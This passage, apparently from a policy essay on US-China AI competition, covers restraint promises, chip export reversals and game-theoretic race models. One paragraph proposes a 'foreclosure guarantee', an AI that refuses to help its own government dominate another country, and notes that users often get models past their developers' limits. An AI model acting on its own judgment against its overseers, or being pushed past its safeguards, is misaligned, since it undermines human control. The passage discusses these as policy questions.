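These doubts seem considerable for now. Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts did not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. In October, Rendall and colleagues found that China was not obviously talking or acting in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to race if belief in a race takes hold.

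This is different from the uncertainty that Bessent defends. Beijing's doubts about whether dominance is achievable reduce its fear, but a promise of restraint has to address its doubts about what Washington would do with dominance. Doubts about whether dominance is achievable are also likely to shrink as American AI gets closer to a decisive lead, so reassurance that is sufficient today may not be later.

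### Measures that would strengthen the promise

Patell and Guest would combine several measures because they expect each to be inadequate alone. Regular diplomacy is the easiest to start. Private assurances are easy to give, but repeated meetings would let American officials find out whether Beijing believed them, and would give Beijing new evidence of American aims after a change of government.

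A promise of restraint from the American government is relevant even though private companies build most of the country's AI. The government can buy what it needs from them, and adversaries may not see much difference between the companies and the state. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered Go, for example, Chinese military researchers linked the company's abilities to American state power.

The government could therefore encourage AI companies to write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how their AI should behave. Patell and Guest think these rules would have some value as a signal even if officials could get around them. Agencies could strengthen the signal by adopting public procedures for changing the rules and auditing any use of a model that lacks them.

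An AI that reliably refused to help its own government dominate another country would offer much more assurance. Patell and Guest call such a measure a "foreclosure guarantee", because it removes the option altogether. Nobody yet knows how to build one. Users can often get models to do things that developers have tried to prevent. An AI might also help with innocent-looking research that leads to a new weapon, which the government could then use without the AI's help. Each generation of AI would also have to refuse to build a successor without the same limits. A method for making an AI's principles permanent could also lock in bad ones.

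Other measures would make it harder for a president to act alone or in secret:

- **War powers.** Congress could insist on consultation before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The wording would matter. A bill from 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end within a day.
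- **Covert action.** The president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert operation begins, but exceptions can keep most members uninformed indefinitely. Congress could narrow them.
- **Secret weapons programs.** The Defense Department could stop placing AI-derived weapons in its most restricted programs, which only a handful of people in Congress may know about.
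- **Appointments.** A president could choose military and political leaders with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, although foreign governments might not notice the record, and the appointees might change once they had more power.

These changes could backfire by encouraging rivals to speed up their own work, because a special rule for AI-derived weapons suggests that the United States may expect to have such weapons soon.

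### Hostages, locks and automatic penalties

To make the penalty large enough, the United States may have to put something valuable at risk. Under an escrow arrangement, a third party would hold American assets and keep or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. In the example, the assets would have to be worth at least 50 to the United States when it could exploit its advantage.

If the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips instead of money. The United States would keep many of its chips in a foreign jurisdiction where it had little control, and would use them remotely as long as it kept its promise. This would be a remarkable step for a government whose export rules restrict who can get advanced chips.

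The chips might also lose value as the United States grew richer, so the deposit could grow over time or include things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. Powerful AI might also help the United States take the chips back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying them as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival. The United States would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder.

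Two other proposals would build the limits into the weapons or the infrastructure. An "active shield" is a weapon that can be used only for defense. The simplest version is a missile that disables itself when it enters an adversary's airspace. It only has to detect its own location, whereas a weapon that unlocks after an enemy attack has to detect that attack, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. Active shields would have to make up much of the arsenal, or the United States could attack with its other weapons.

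"Automatic degradation" would lock or destroy important American assets after a first strike, for example by cutting power to military data centers. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a somewhat similar feature, under which UN sanctions returned automatically after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm that cut power to data centers could be disastrous.

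Critics can fairly say that a rival couldn't verify many of these measures. It would need to know that the shields were real and that no unrestricted systems existed elsewhere. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that could let states check certain claims about each other's AI, or require several states' approval for a large training run. But nobody has yet devised tests that a determined developer can't cheat, and nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance.

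Verification may also be insufficient, because detecting a violation doesn't necessarily stop it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that agreements based on verification alone would become unstable if states thought a rival might gamble on gaining a decisive advantage. Escrow has an advantage here because the host only has to notice an attack, not inspect American laboratories, though covert interference might be hard to notice.

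The objection that restraint would require too much of the United States is harder to answer. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the country would accept such large limits on its sovereignty today, and they aren't sure that it should. If a rival is certain that Washington will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it to trample its rivals, they think credible restraint might take technical breakthroughs as well as a major policy effort. Their case for starting now depends on the rival being less certain, because modest measures could then keep its fear below the level at which it would attack.

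### Sharing knowledge with the country behind

A leader could also keep rewarding its rival for holding back. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the leading state shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue "transformative AI", the breakthrough that decides the race. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes its research, the pact ends for good and they go back to racing for as long as each finds it worthwhile.

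The laggard gets useful technology without paying to develop it, and the leader can expect to reach the breakthrough first. Both also face fewer accidents, because only the leader is trying out new designs and the laggard receives designs that have already worked.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing knowledge works. Under a cash agreement, the gap keeps growing until the laggard is too far behind to resume the race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. If the laggard expects this, it won't agree. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep honoring the pact.

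When the stakes are high, a pact may hold only if the gap between leader and laggard falls within a narrow range. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind would break the pact because it has a good chance of overtaking. A leader three or more ahead would break it because it has little to fear. Both keep the pact only when the gap is two. This counts against seeking as large a lead as possible, at least if Washington also wants such a pact.

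The pact also works only if ordinary AI advances aren't too valuable. If they are, the leader and the laggard both do better by racing, whatever the size of the gap between them. That may be a serious obstacle now that AI has so many commercial uses.

The pact can hold even when monitoring is imperfect. In some versions of the model, the laggard could do research in secret but chooses not to, because the cost and the risk of an accident outweigh its small chance of winning. Secret research becomes more tempting as fewer steps remain before the breakthrough.

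Stafford and Trager compare their pact to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and received access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology in 1967 and 1968, after countries without nuclear weapons objected to permanent second-class status. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about forty could build them.

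It is difficult to know how much of this success came from sharing technology. Some studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons program less likely. Many countries also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, whereas China would have no such protection against the United States if it gave up the race.

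The model also ends when somebody reaches transformative AI, and nothing in the pact limits what the winner does next. China would be agreeing to come second in exchange for a steady supply of older technology. To do so safely, it would need some reason to believe that the United States would leave it alone afterward.

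## Does unpredictable access to chips make a rival race harder?

A laggard that accepts second place in return for technology needs a reliable supply of it. Chinese companies have not been able to count on American chips, and the effect on the race isn't obvious. A company that doesn't know which chips it can buy next year may delay its plans until it knows. But a country that fears a cut-off has a reason to build its own chip industry quickly.

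### Insurance and delay

Suppose China would have to spend 30 to build a domestic supply of AI chips, and would lose 100 if it were cut off from American chips without that supply. If the chance of a cut-off is *p*, the domestic supply saves 100*p* on average, so it is worth building if *p* is above 30 percent.

| American policy | Chance of a cut-off | Expected loss without domestic chips | Is it worth spending 30? |
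|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable sales | 10% | 10 | No |
| Frequent reversals | 40% | 40 | Yes |
| Permanent ban | 100% | 100 | Yes |

Reversals give China more reason to build its own chips than dependable sales do, but less than a permanent ban does. Under the ban, domestic chips are worth 70 more than they cost, compared with 10 more under the reversals. If they instead cost 50 to build, only the ban would make them worthwhile.

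Reversals still have a drawback for an American government that wants to slow China down. If sales are dependable, China gets American chips and has little reason to build its own. If a ban is well enforced, China builds its own chips but goes without American ones. If policy keeps reversing, China builds its own and also gets American chips some of the time.

Suppose Beijing can wait a year to learn whether the cut-off will happen, instead of having to decide at once as before. If the cut-off happens, starting late costs the same 30, plus another 40 for the chips China has to do without while it builds. Building now costs 30 for certain, and waiting costs 70 with probability *p*, so Beijing should build now only if *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. The reversals put *p* at 40 percent, so in this version Beijing waits.

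The result depends on how much China would lose by starting late. If it lost only 10 while it caught up, it would wait unless a cut-off was more than 75 percent likely. If it lost 70 or more, starting late would be no better than never building, and the threshold would return to 30 percent. Chip factories and the skills to run them take years to develop, so building early as insurance should usually be the better choice there. A company choosing its next batch of servers can change course much faster and has more to gain by waiting.

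### Evidence from other industries

In *Foreign Political Risk and Technological Change*, Flynn, Levy and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of insurance across the American economy. In their model, the least productive companies always import a part they need, and the most productive always make it at home. Companies in between become "insurance innovators", which develop a domestic technology in case the foreign supply fails. When the risk of a disruption rises, more companies do this, and the foreign supplier loses sales even if the disruption never comes.

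To test the model, they weighted yearly scores of political risk in each foreign country by how heavily each American industry had relied on imports from that country before 2000. Using the old import shares meant an industry couldn't affect the measure by changing suppliers. When an industry's exposure to risk rose by one standard deviation, its patents rose by about 22 percent. In a separate test on minerals, which weighted risk by where the deposits are, the figure was 27 percent. Research spending by public companies also rose with exposure.

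The increase came after the risk. Flynn and colleagues repeated the test using risk in the countries each industry exported to, and found no effect. This makes it more likely that companies were responding to threats to their supplies rather than to foreign trouble in general.

When they extended the analysis to other countries, they found that risk in allied countries had little or no effect on patents, while risk in countries outside an alliance raised them. The response was concentrated in industries that already held many patents. Both results suggest that a technologically strong country would respond to doubts about a rival's chips. But a 10 percent rise in exposure was associated with less than 1 percent more patents in the worldwide data, compared with about 3 percent more in the American data.

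Unpredictability does lasting harm to the supplier's sales. After political risk rose in an exporting country, its exports fell 32 percent more in industries that sold mainly to highly innovative markets than in those that sold to the least innovative. If American chips follow this pattern, Washington can't count on regaining its Chinese customers by becoming dependable later.

The study is only indirect evidence about export licenses. Its risk scores cover unstable governments, corruption, the risk of a state seizing investments and similar dangers. Two reversals of a chip rule in one year would hardly change them. Almost all of the extra American patents came from private companies, whereas the Chinese government leads much of its country's effort. The response was also larger over decades than from year to year. Flynn and colleagues suggest this may be partly because companies respond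 more to lasting risks than to passing ones. If so, a settled ban would spur more Chinese innovation than a series of reversals, as it does in the example.

Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão found evidence in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (2017) that the threat of higher tariffs led some Chinese companies to delay the investments they needed to sell in the United States. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its normal American tariff rates came up for renewal every year, and losing them would have raised tariffs steeply. Joining removed most of that threat, although the tariffs Chinese exporters paid hardly changed. Handley and Limão attribute more than a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005 to the reduced threat.

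The two studies are compatible, because uncertainty discouraged companies from investing in a trading relationship and encouraged them to invest in doing without one. Uncertainty should therefore favor Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, in two ways. It should discourage Chinese laboratories from writing software for Nvidia's chips, which makes them more dependent on American supply, and encourage them to adapt that software to Huawei's chips, which makes them less dependent.

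However, Huawei also faces uncertainty. A factory planned for a market without Nvidia may lose money if Washington lets Nvidia back in, so the possibility that Washington will allow sales at any time could delay Chinese investment. In The Star's *Does Trump’s Nvidia chip flip reveal anxieties on both sides*, Zhao Minghao, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, said the main purpose of Trump's offer to allow H200 sales was to slow China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry. Beijing can protect Huawei from this risk by limiting Nvidia's sales in China, even if Washington allows them.

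### How China has responded

Beijing has done roughly that with the H200. In July, according to The Information, Chinese officials told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000, less than a quarter of the H200s and similar AMD chips that Washington had licensed by May. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference, or running a trained model.

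AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which relayed that report, described the result in early November. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, and several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Nvidia gave no reason for ending its shipments. In the quarter that ended on October 25, it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family, AsiaOne reported.

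Bessent attributes the few orders to China building its own chips. That is probably right about the government, but Chinese companies still want the H200 enough to pay much more for it. By the end of October, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. According to CSIS's *Export Controls*, Beijing limits imports anyway because it sees domestic chips as the best long-run guarantee of its security.

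A company and a government can reasonably disagree about how much to guard against losing access to chips. An internet company benefits from a better chip right away, and if the supply stops, its competitors lose it too. The government has to worry about the whole country losing its supply at once. Beijing may therefore do more to prepare for a cutoff than Chinese companies would on their own.

Those companies are still ordering American hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. They may be stockpiling in case the rules change again. But demand for AI services in China is growing so fast that they might have placed the same order if the rules had never changed.

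Chinese AI developers have also rented chips abroad. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes remote access through the cloud as an easy way around limits on physical exports. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell, a newer Nvidia product that Washington bans from China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, said the training may have taken place in data centers outside China. The investment bank Jefferies expected the November rule on such data centers to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in revenue the next year. Not all of the lost revenue would be from Chinese business, but the estimate suggests that renting had become a large part of China's chip supply.

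China thus seems to be protecting itself selectively. Domestic chips are good enough for inference, so it is moving that work to them, but it still relies on American chips for its most demanding training. The market figures fit this. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Chinese chips had more than half of China's AI chip market, while Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. Analysts expect the Chinese share to reach 90%, the figure in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

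ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported in October that, according to Huawei's Eric Xu, the company's Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China. Huawei is using its own data and concedes that Nvidia's share is hard to establish. Its next AI chip, the Ascend 960, should go on sale in 2027. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) notes that Huawei still trails Nvidia's best.

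Market share can also rise without any increase in output. If Chinese companies bought 70 American chips and 30 domestic ones last year, and this year both governments' restrictions cut the American number to 20, the domestic share doubles from 30 to 60 percent even if Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers made no more chips. Showing that the insurance is working would require figures for how many chips Chinese factories produce and how well those chips perform.

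### Would China have done this anyway?

The simplest objection to blaming the reversals is that China's chip program predates them. In 2014 China set up a national fund to invest in chips, and the fund's third and largest round, of 344 billion yuan, came in May 2024. Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the October 2023 controls, already described China and others as trying to speed up the replacement of American technology. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Export controls were supposed to keep Chinese factories from going beyond 14 or 16 nanometers (a smaller number means a more advanced process), but this processor was a 7-nanometer chip, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts.

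All of this happened before Washington started reversing itself on the H20 in 2025, but at least some of it came after the controls began. Thomas Howell, the trade lawyer who wrote CSIS's *Export Controls*, thinks the controls led China to accelerate its efforts. He opposes expanding them, so he is likely to emphasize their drawbacks, but his account fits the example, in which a lasting ban is the strongest reason to build.

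Chinese reactions to the H200 offer also suggest that the reversals were not decisive. Many Chinese commentators saw the offer as a Trojan horse meant to keep China dependent on American technology. A few months earlier, state media had similarly called the H20 unsafe and urged buyers to boycott it. People who believe that American chips are meant to keep China dependent have little reason to want a more reliable supply, which might deepen that dependence.

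Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University expected the H200 decision to bring "a more volatile, transactional model of tech containment". He thought uncertainty about the controls could strengthen Beijing's resolve to depend less on foreign technology, but said that allowing the H200 would not change China's policy of replacing American chips faster. Chen Li, of the Beijing think tank Anbound, also expected American policy to become more volatile and saw no effect on the long-term separation of the two countries' technology. The Star reports both views. The Communist Party had approved an outline for the next five-year plan, which called for breakthroughs in chips, two months before Trump offered the H200. But that was three months after the reversal on the H20, which could have influenced the outline.

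*Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, by Hsu, a fellow at the Hudson Institute in Washington, makes the insurance argument more directly. Hsu writes that Chinese companies learned from "repeated rounds of export controls" that they could lose access abruptly, and that a worse chip they can count on is now worth more to them than a better one they can't. This is plausible, although the black-market prices suggest that many companies still put a high value on the better chip. China could also have learned this lesson from the controls of 2022 and 2023, which only got tighter.

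In the example, if Beijing's fear of a cut-off was already high, any fear the reversals added wouldn't matter much. Suppose that after 2022 Beijing put the chance of a cut-off at 60 percent. A reversal that raised it to 80 percent, or a friendly one that lowered it to 50, would leave it above the 30 percent threshold, so Beijing would build either way. It might build faster or spend more at 80 percent, so an effect of the reversals would most likely be found in its pace or spending.

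A broader version of the objection holds that commerce and domestic politics drive the race, whatever the two governments signal. AI companies compete for customers, and Chinese ones would want more chips even if relations between Washington and Beijing were excellent. Li attributes the growing demand for domestic chips to China's rapid construction of AI infrastructure. Trump's decision to allow the H200 followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. An official in Beijing who knows this has some reason to treat the decision as evidence of Nvidia's influence rather than of how Washington would use a lead in AI.

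Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the H200 decision to have little effect for a different reason. He thought American computing capacity would grow so much that the gap with China would widen anyway, unless Washington did something as extreme as letting Nvidia sell all its chips there.

This objection is persuasive about the overall direction of Chinese policy, but it doesn't show that American policy has no effect. Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia to get around an American restriction, and they wouldn't need to if they could buy the same chips at home. They respond quickly to changes in which chips Washington lets them have, but there is much less evidence that they or their government respond to how often Washington changes the rules.

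### Self-reliance and recklessness

Even if the reversals sped up China's chip program, they wouldn't necessarily have made the race more dangerous, because a country can build chip factories without cutting corners on safety. Self-reliance could affect each of the three measures of race stability differently.

Unpredictable access to chips may slow Chinese AI for a time. Engineers lose months of work on improving a model when they have to move it to weaker chips, and a laboratory with less computing power can train fewer large models. Later, a strong Chinese chip industry would remove that limit and most of Washington's ability to slow China down.

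Safety effort could suffer most before China's domestic chips are ready. A Chinese laboratory might rent a cluster in Malaysia without knowing whether the operator will get an American license by February. Each week it spent testing a model for dangerous behavior would delay training the next one, and it might not have the cluster in March. That uncertainty would encourage it to rush the tests, whereas a laboratory with its own dependable chips could finish them and train later.

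Domestic chips might even make restraint easier. In the game of holding back, a state with less to lose by falling behind needed less confidence in the other's restraint. China might be in this position if it had a chip industry that no foreign government could shut down, since it could pause and still catch up.

A drawback of self-reliance is that it would give China less reason to avoid a war over Taiwan. Such a war would probably stop TSMC's production, which would hurt China less if it had enough chips of its own.

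There is little evidence about what Chinese laboratories do about safety. In the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, the two Chinese companies it assessed. No American company got better than a C+. The institute cautioned that companies score higher on the index for publishing information and setting rules for themselves, which is less common in China, where the government already regulates advanced AI. Grades from one edition also can't show whether the chip reversals made safety worse, because that would require knowing what the companies did before the reversals.

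### Separating the reversals from the controls

The reversals came when controls were already tight, demand for AI was surging, and Beijing was itself restricting imports. To isolate the effect of the reversals, researchers would have to compare Chinese companies that faced similar controls but different numbers of reversals.

Washington banned, allowed and renegotiated sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China within a few months of 2025, but it has kept Nvidia's Blackwell chips off limits throughout. If the reversals themselves matter, any Chinese companies that had built their systems around the H20 should have moved to Huawei faster after April 2025 than companies that had already given up on American chips or used only products that were never in doubt. They also should not have moved back when the licenses returned in July. Monthly records of orders, engineers' time and software written for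 each type of chip could show whether this happened. If the companies moved in April and returned in July, they were reacting only to whether they could get the chip.

Chinese officials complicated the comparison by discouraging purchases of the H20 soon after the US allowed its sale again. Researchers would need to know when each company received this guidance, and the Chinese government has published little of it. Other countries might provide a clearer test. If buyers in countries such as India switched to Chinese chips while the AI Diffusion Rule threatened to limit their purchases of US chips, and stayed with Chinese chips after the US dropped the rule, China's import policy could not be the reason.

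The useful records for measuring recklessness are inside the laboratories. They include how long each laboratory tests a model between the end of training and release, how much computing power it gives to safety work, and whether either figure drops when its chip supply is in doubt. If a laboratory shortened its tests in the weeks before a licensing deadline and lengthened them once it had its license, that would be good evidence that uncertainty makes the race more reckless. If its testing stayed the same through every change in the rules, the reversals would mostly affect where China gets its chips.

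## Does reducing uncertainty calm a race?

Records of how long a laboratory tests its AI models would also give its rivals a good idea of when to expect its next one. Diplomats tend to treat that kind of openness as calming, and in the two-state game of holding back, each state benefited from knowing that the other meant to hold back. But some models of technology races suggest that knowing how advanced a rival's AI is can make states more reckless.

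### How far ahead or behind the rival is

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built one of the simplest of these models. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the enmity between it and the winner if another team wins safely.

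Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. The teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), or only their own, or everybody's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | *μ* | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everybody's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

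When *μ* is 2, the strongest possible team leads the weakest by twice what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions. Taking risks then matters less, so the race is safer.

Complete ignorance is always the safest of the three. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and can be careful if it is strong, so the danger comes from races in which both teams are weak. If each also knows the other's capability, the gap between them determines how careful the leader can be. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, because at any higher level the second team could overtake it by dropping its own precautions. A leader that is ahead by 1 can be completely safe. Two strong teams may well be close in capability, and openness then makes them reckless when each would have been careful knowing only its own capability. In the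 last row of the table, however, losing is less painful, so the second team has less reason to drop its precautions to overcome a narrow gap, and openness is safer than private knowledge.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that a team doesn't know its own capability was close to the truth, since organizations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That assumption describes the leading laboratories in 2026 poorly, so the last two columns are the more useful comparison.

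### When luck matters

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states again choose how safe to be, and their performance is again capability minus safety. But a state whose performance is ahead by *d* now wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)),

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. As *m* grows, the outcome depends more and more on performance. A state's expected payoff is

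(its chance of winning × its safety level) + (1 − *η*) × (the rival's chance of winning × the rival's safety level),

where *η* is enmity.

Suppose two states have the same capability, enmity is 0.9, and both have chosen a safety level of 0.8. Each expects a payoff of 0.44. If one state cut its safety to 0.7, its performance would be 0.1 higher than the other's.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a 0.1 lead | Payoff from cutting safety alone |
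|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.53 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.70 |

The cut isn't worth making at *m* = 1, but at *m* = 10 it clearly is for both of them. If both make it, they are level again, each with a payoff of about 0.39, and the chance of disaster has risen from 20 to 30 percent.

These two states knew they were level. Suppose instead that one knows it is 0.5 ahead in capability, with *m* at 10. If it raises its safety level from 0.8 to 0.9 while its rival stays at 0.8, its payoff rises from 0.80 to 0.89. When the states were level, the same step would have reduced its payoff from 0.44 to 0.30. Learning a rival's capability therefore makes a leader more careful if the gap is wide and both sides less careful if it is narrow.

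Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the balance between these effects depends on decisiveness (*m*). In the example they plot, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below 6 and private knowledge is safer when it is above 6. (At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 percent chance of winning.) This is because the danger with public knowledge comes from states that know they are level, and these quickly become careful as decisiveness falls, since cutting corners gains them less. With private knowledge, the danger comes largely from states that know they are weak, which become careful more slowly and win more often by luck as decisiveness falls.

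The model leaves out some things that matter for AI. In its basic form, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests also cause a disaster, both states became less careful, because each bore the full burden of its precautions but got only part of the benefit. States in the model also can't respond to bad news by spending more, although governments often do.

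That omission weakens the historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as a case of private information, in which a state that thinks it is far behind takes risks. They think the United States might not have raced if Moscow had proved its claims. Yet the Soviet Union proved its lead in satellites by launching Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States still raced. They explain this by saying that the satellite gap was small. That is true in hindsight, since the first American satellite followed four months later, but an official in Washington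 in late 1957 would have had trouble telling which gap was small. A larger missile force is also not evidence that anyone was careless in building it.

### Keeping capabilities secret

In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues saw AI as an early-stage race in which nobody could be sure which efforts would pay off. They cited experts who expected transformative AI to be decades away, and warned that hype about rapid, certain progress could make states cut corners. AI has since advanced much faster than those experts expected. If the race is now close and has become more decisive, as they think races do in their final stages, then keeping capabilities secret is safer under their model.

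But a government can keep only part of its country's AI secret. Laboratories release many of their models and advertise how well they perform, so Washington and Beijing both have a fair idea of the gap between their public models. A government can still hide unreleased models, which would matter most late in a race. A rival has to guess how capable those models are, and may guess too high. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the Manhattan Project, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

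The model doesn't include states' choices about what to reveal. Suppose a government publishes its laboratories' results when they are ahead and stops when they fall behind. After a few years, its rival will infer from silence that they are behind. To prevent this, the government would have to keep quiet when they are ahead too, and so would its companies, even though publicity helps them attract customers and investors.

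Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust when the teams need an agreement. This is a serious problem for a promise of restraint, which a rival is unlikely to believe if it suspects hidden systems. So secrecy about capabilities might lead laboratories to test more carefully while giving generals more reason to consider a preventive attack. None of these race models includes an attack, so they can't show which effect is larger.

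### Whether superintelligence is within reach

States may also be unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that some uncertainty about this makes a pause more attractive. Two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe, but they describe their model in enough detail for others to check it.

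Each of two states either pauses or races. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI. A state that wins safely gets 1, and in a catastrophe both states lose *C*, which may be much more than 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* is 1.

There are four possible outcomes. The examples here come from putting numbers into their formulas, with *W* set to 1 and little uncertainty about the technology.

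| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | The states are level and *C* is 1 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to, and otherwise races | The states are level and *C* is 5 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | The states are level and *C* is 10 |
| Subversion | Only the leader pauses | One state is 0.2 ahead and *C* is 2 |

"Trust" is the assurance game described at the start of this discussion, and signals of intent matter most there. In the subversion example, the leader has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to proceed safely, while the laggard can win only by cutting corners. Reassurance about the leader's plans would not change the laggard's choice, because the laggard already knows the leader has paused and races anyway.

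For two level states, a mutual pause can hold once *C* reaches a certain minimum. The same formulas show how much this depends on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Lowest *C* at which a mutual pause holds |
|---|---|
| Low uncertainty, winner takes all, 15% risk from racing | 1.6 |
| Uncertainty doubled | 0.8 |
| Winner's advantage reduced to 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Risk from racing reduced to 5% | 2.9 |

Doubling the uncertainty halves the minimum and encourages a pause about as much as reducing the winner's advantage by 30 percent. Roussel and colleagues based the 15 percent on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. A government that thought racing was much safer than that would need to fear catastrophe more before it paused.

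In Roussel and colleagues' model, somebody always builds superintelligence, even though they describe the uncertainty as doubt about whether it is possible. Their measure of uncertainty, *σ*, only changes how far a lead improves the chance of winning. It is the reciprocal of Emery-Xu and colleagues' measure of decisiveness, *m*, so a *σ* of 0.1 corresponds to an *m* of 10, and 0.2 to an *m* of 5. So although the two models agree that luck makes states more careful, they don't provide two separate pieces of evidence.

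Real doubt about feasibility, by contrast, would change a state's decision only if racing had drawbacks or benefits apart from superintelligence. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that nobody can build superintelligence, and that both states then end up with the same payoff whether they paused or raced. Each state's choice matters only in the other 60 percent of cases, where the comparison between pausing and racing is the same as before. In practice, data centers are expensive, which favors pausing when superintelligence may be impossible, but they also earn money from ordinary AI services, which favors building them anyway.

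Pausing in the model is also more attractive than a real moratorium might be. Two states that pause still get superintelligence, only without the risk, and one of them wins the race. A real moratorium might delay the benefits for decades. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further than Roussel and colleagues and argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In Roussel and colleagues' model, that is true only when the fear of catastrophe is large enough.

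Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view of technological uncertainty in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She argues that the danger comes mostly from the long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, because ambiguity makes miscalculation more likely. Developing AGI faster could improve stability by shortening that period. Both Kreps and Roussel's group could be right, because uncertainty might make laboratories more careful and governments more likely to misjudge one another. But her solution works only if the uncertainty ends when AGI arrives. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that AGI's emergence might be neither discrete nor observable. In that case, developing AGI faster could bring on a more dangerous period that is just as ambiguous.

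### Where the danger begins

States might agree that some level of AI would be disastrous without knowing where that level is. The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from climate change research. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg put people in groups of ten and let each player contribute tokens to a common account. If a group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone in the group lost money.

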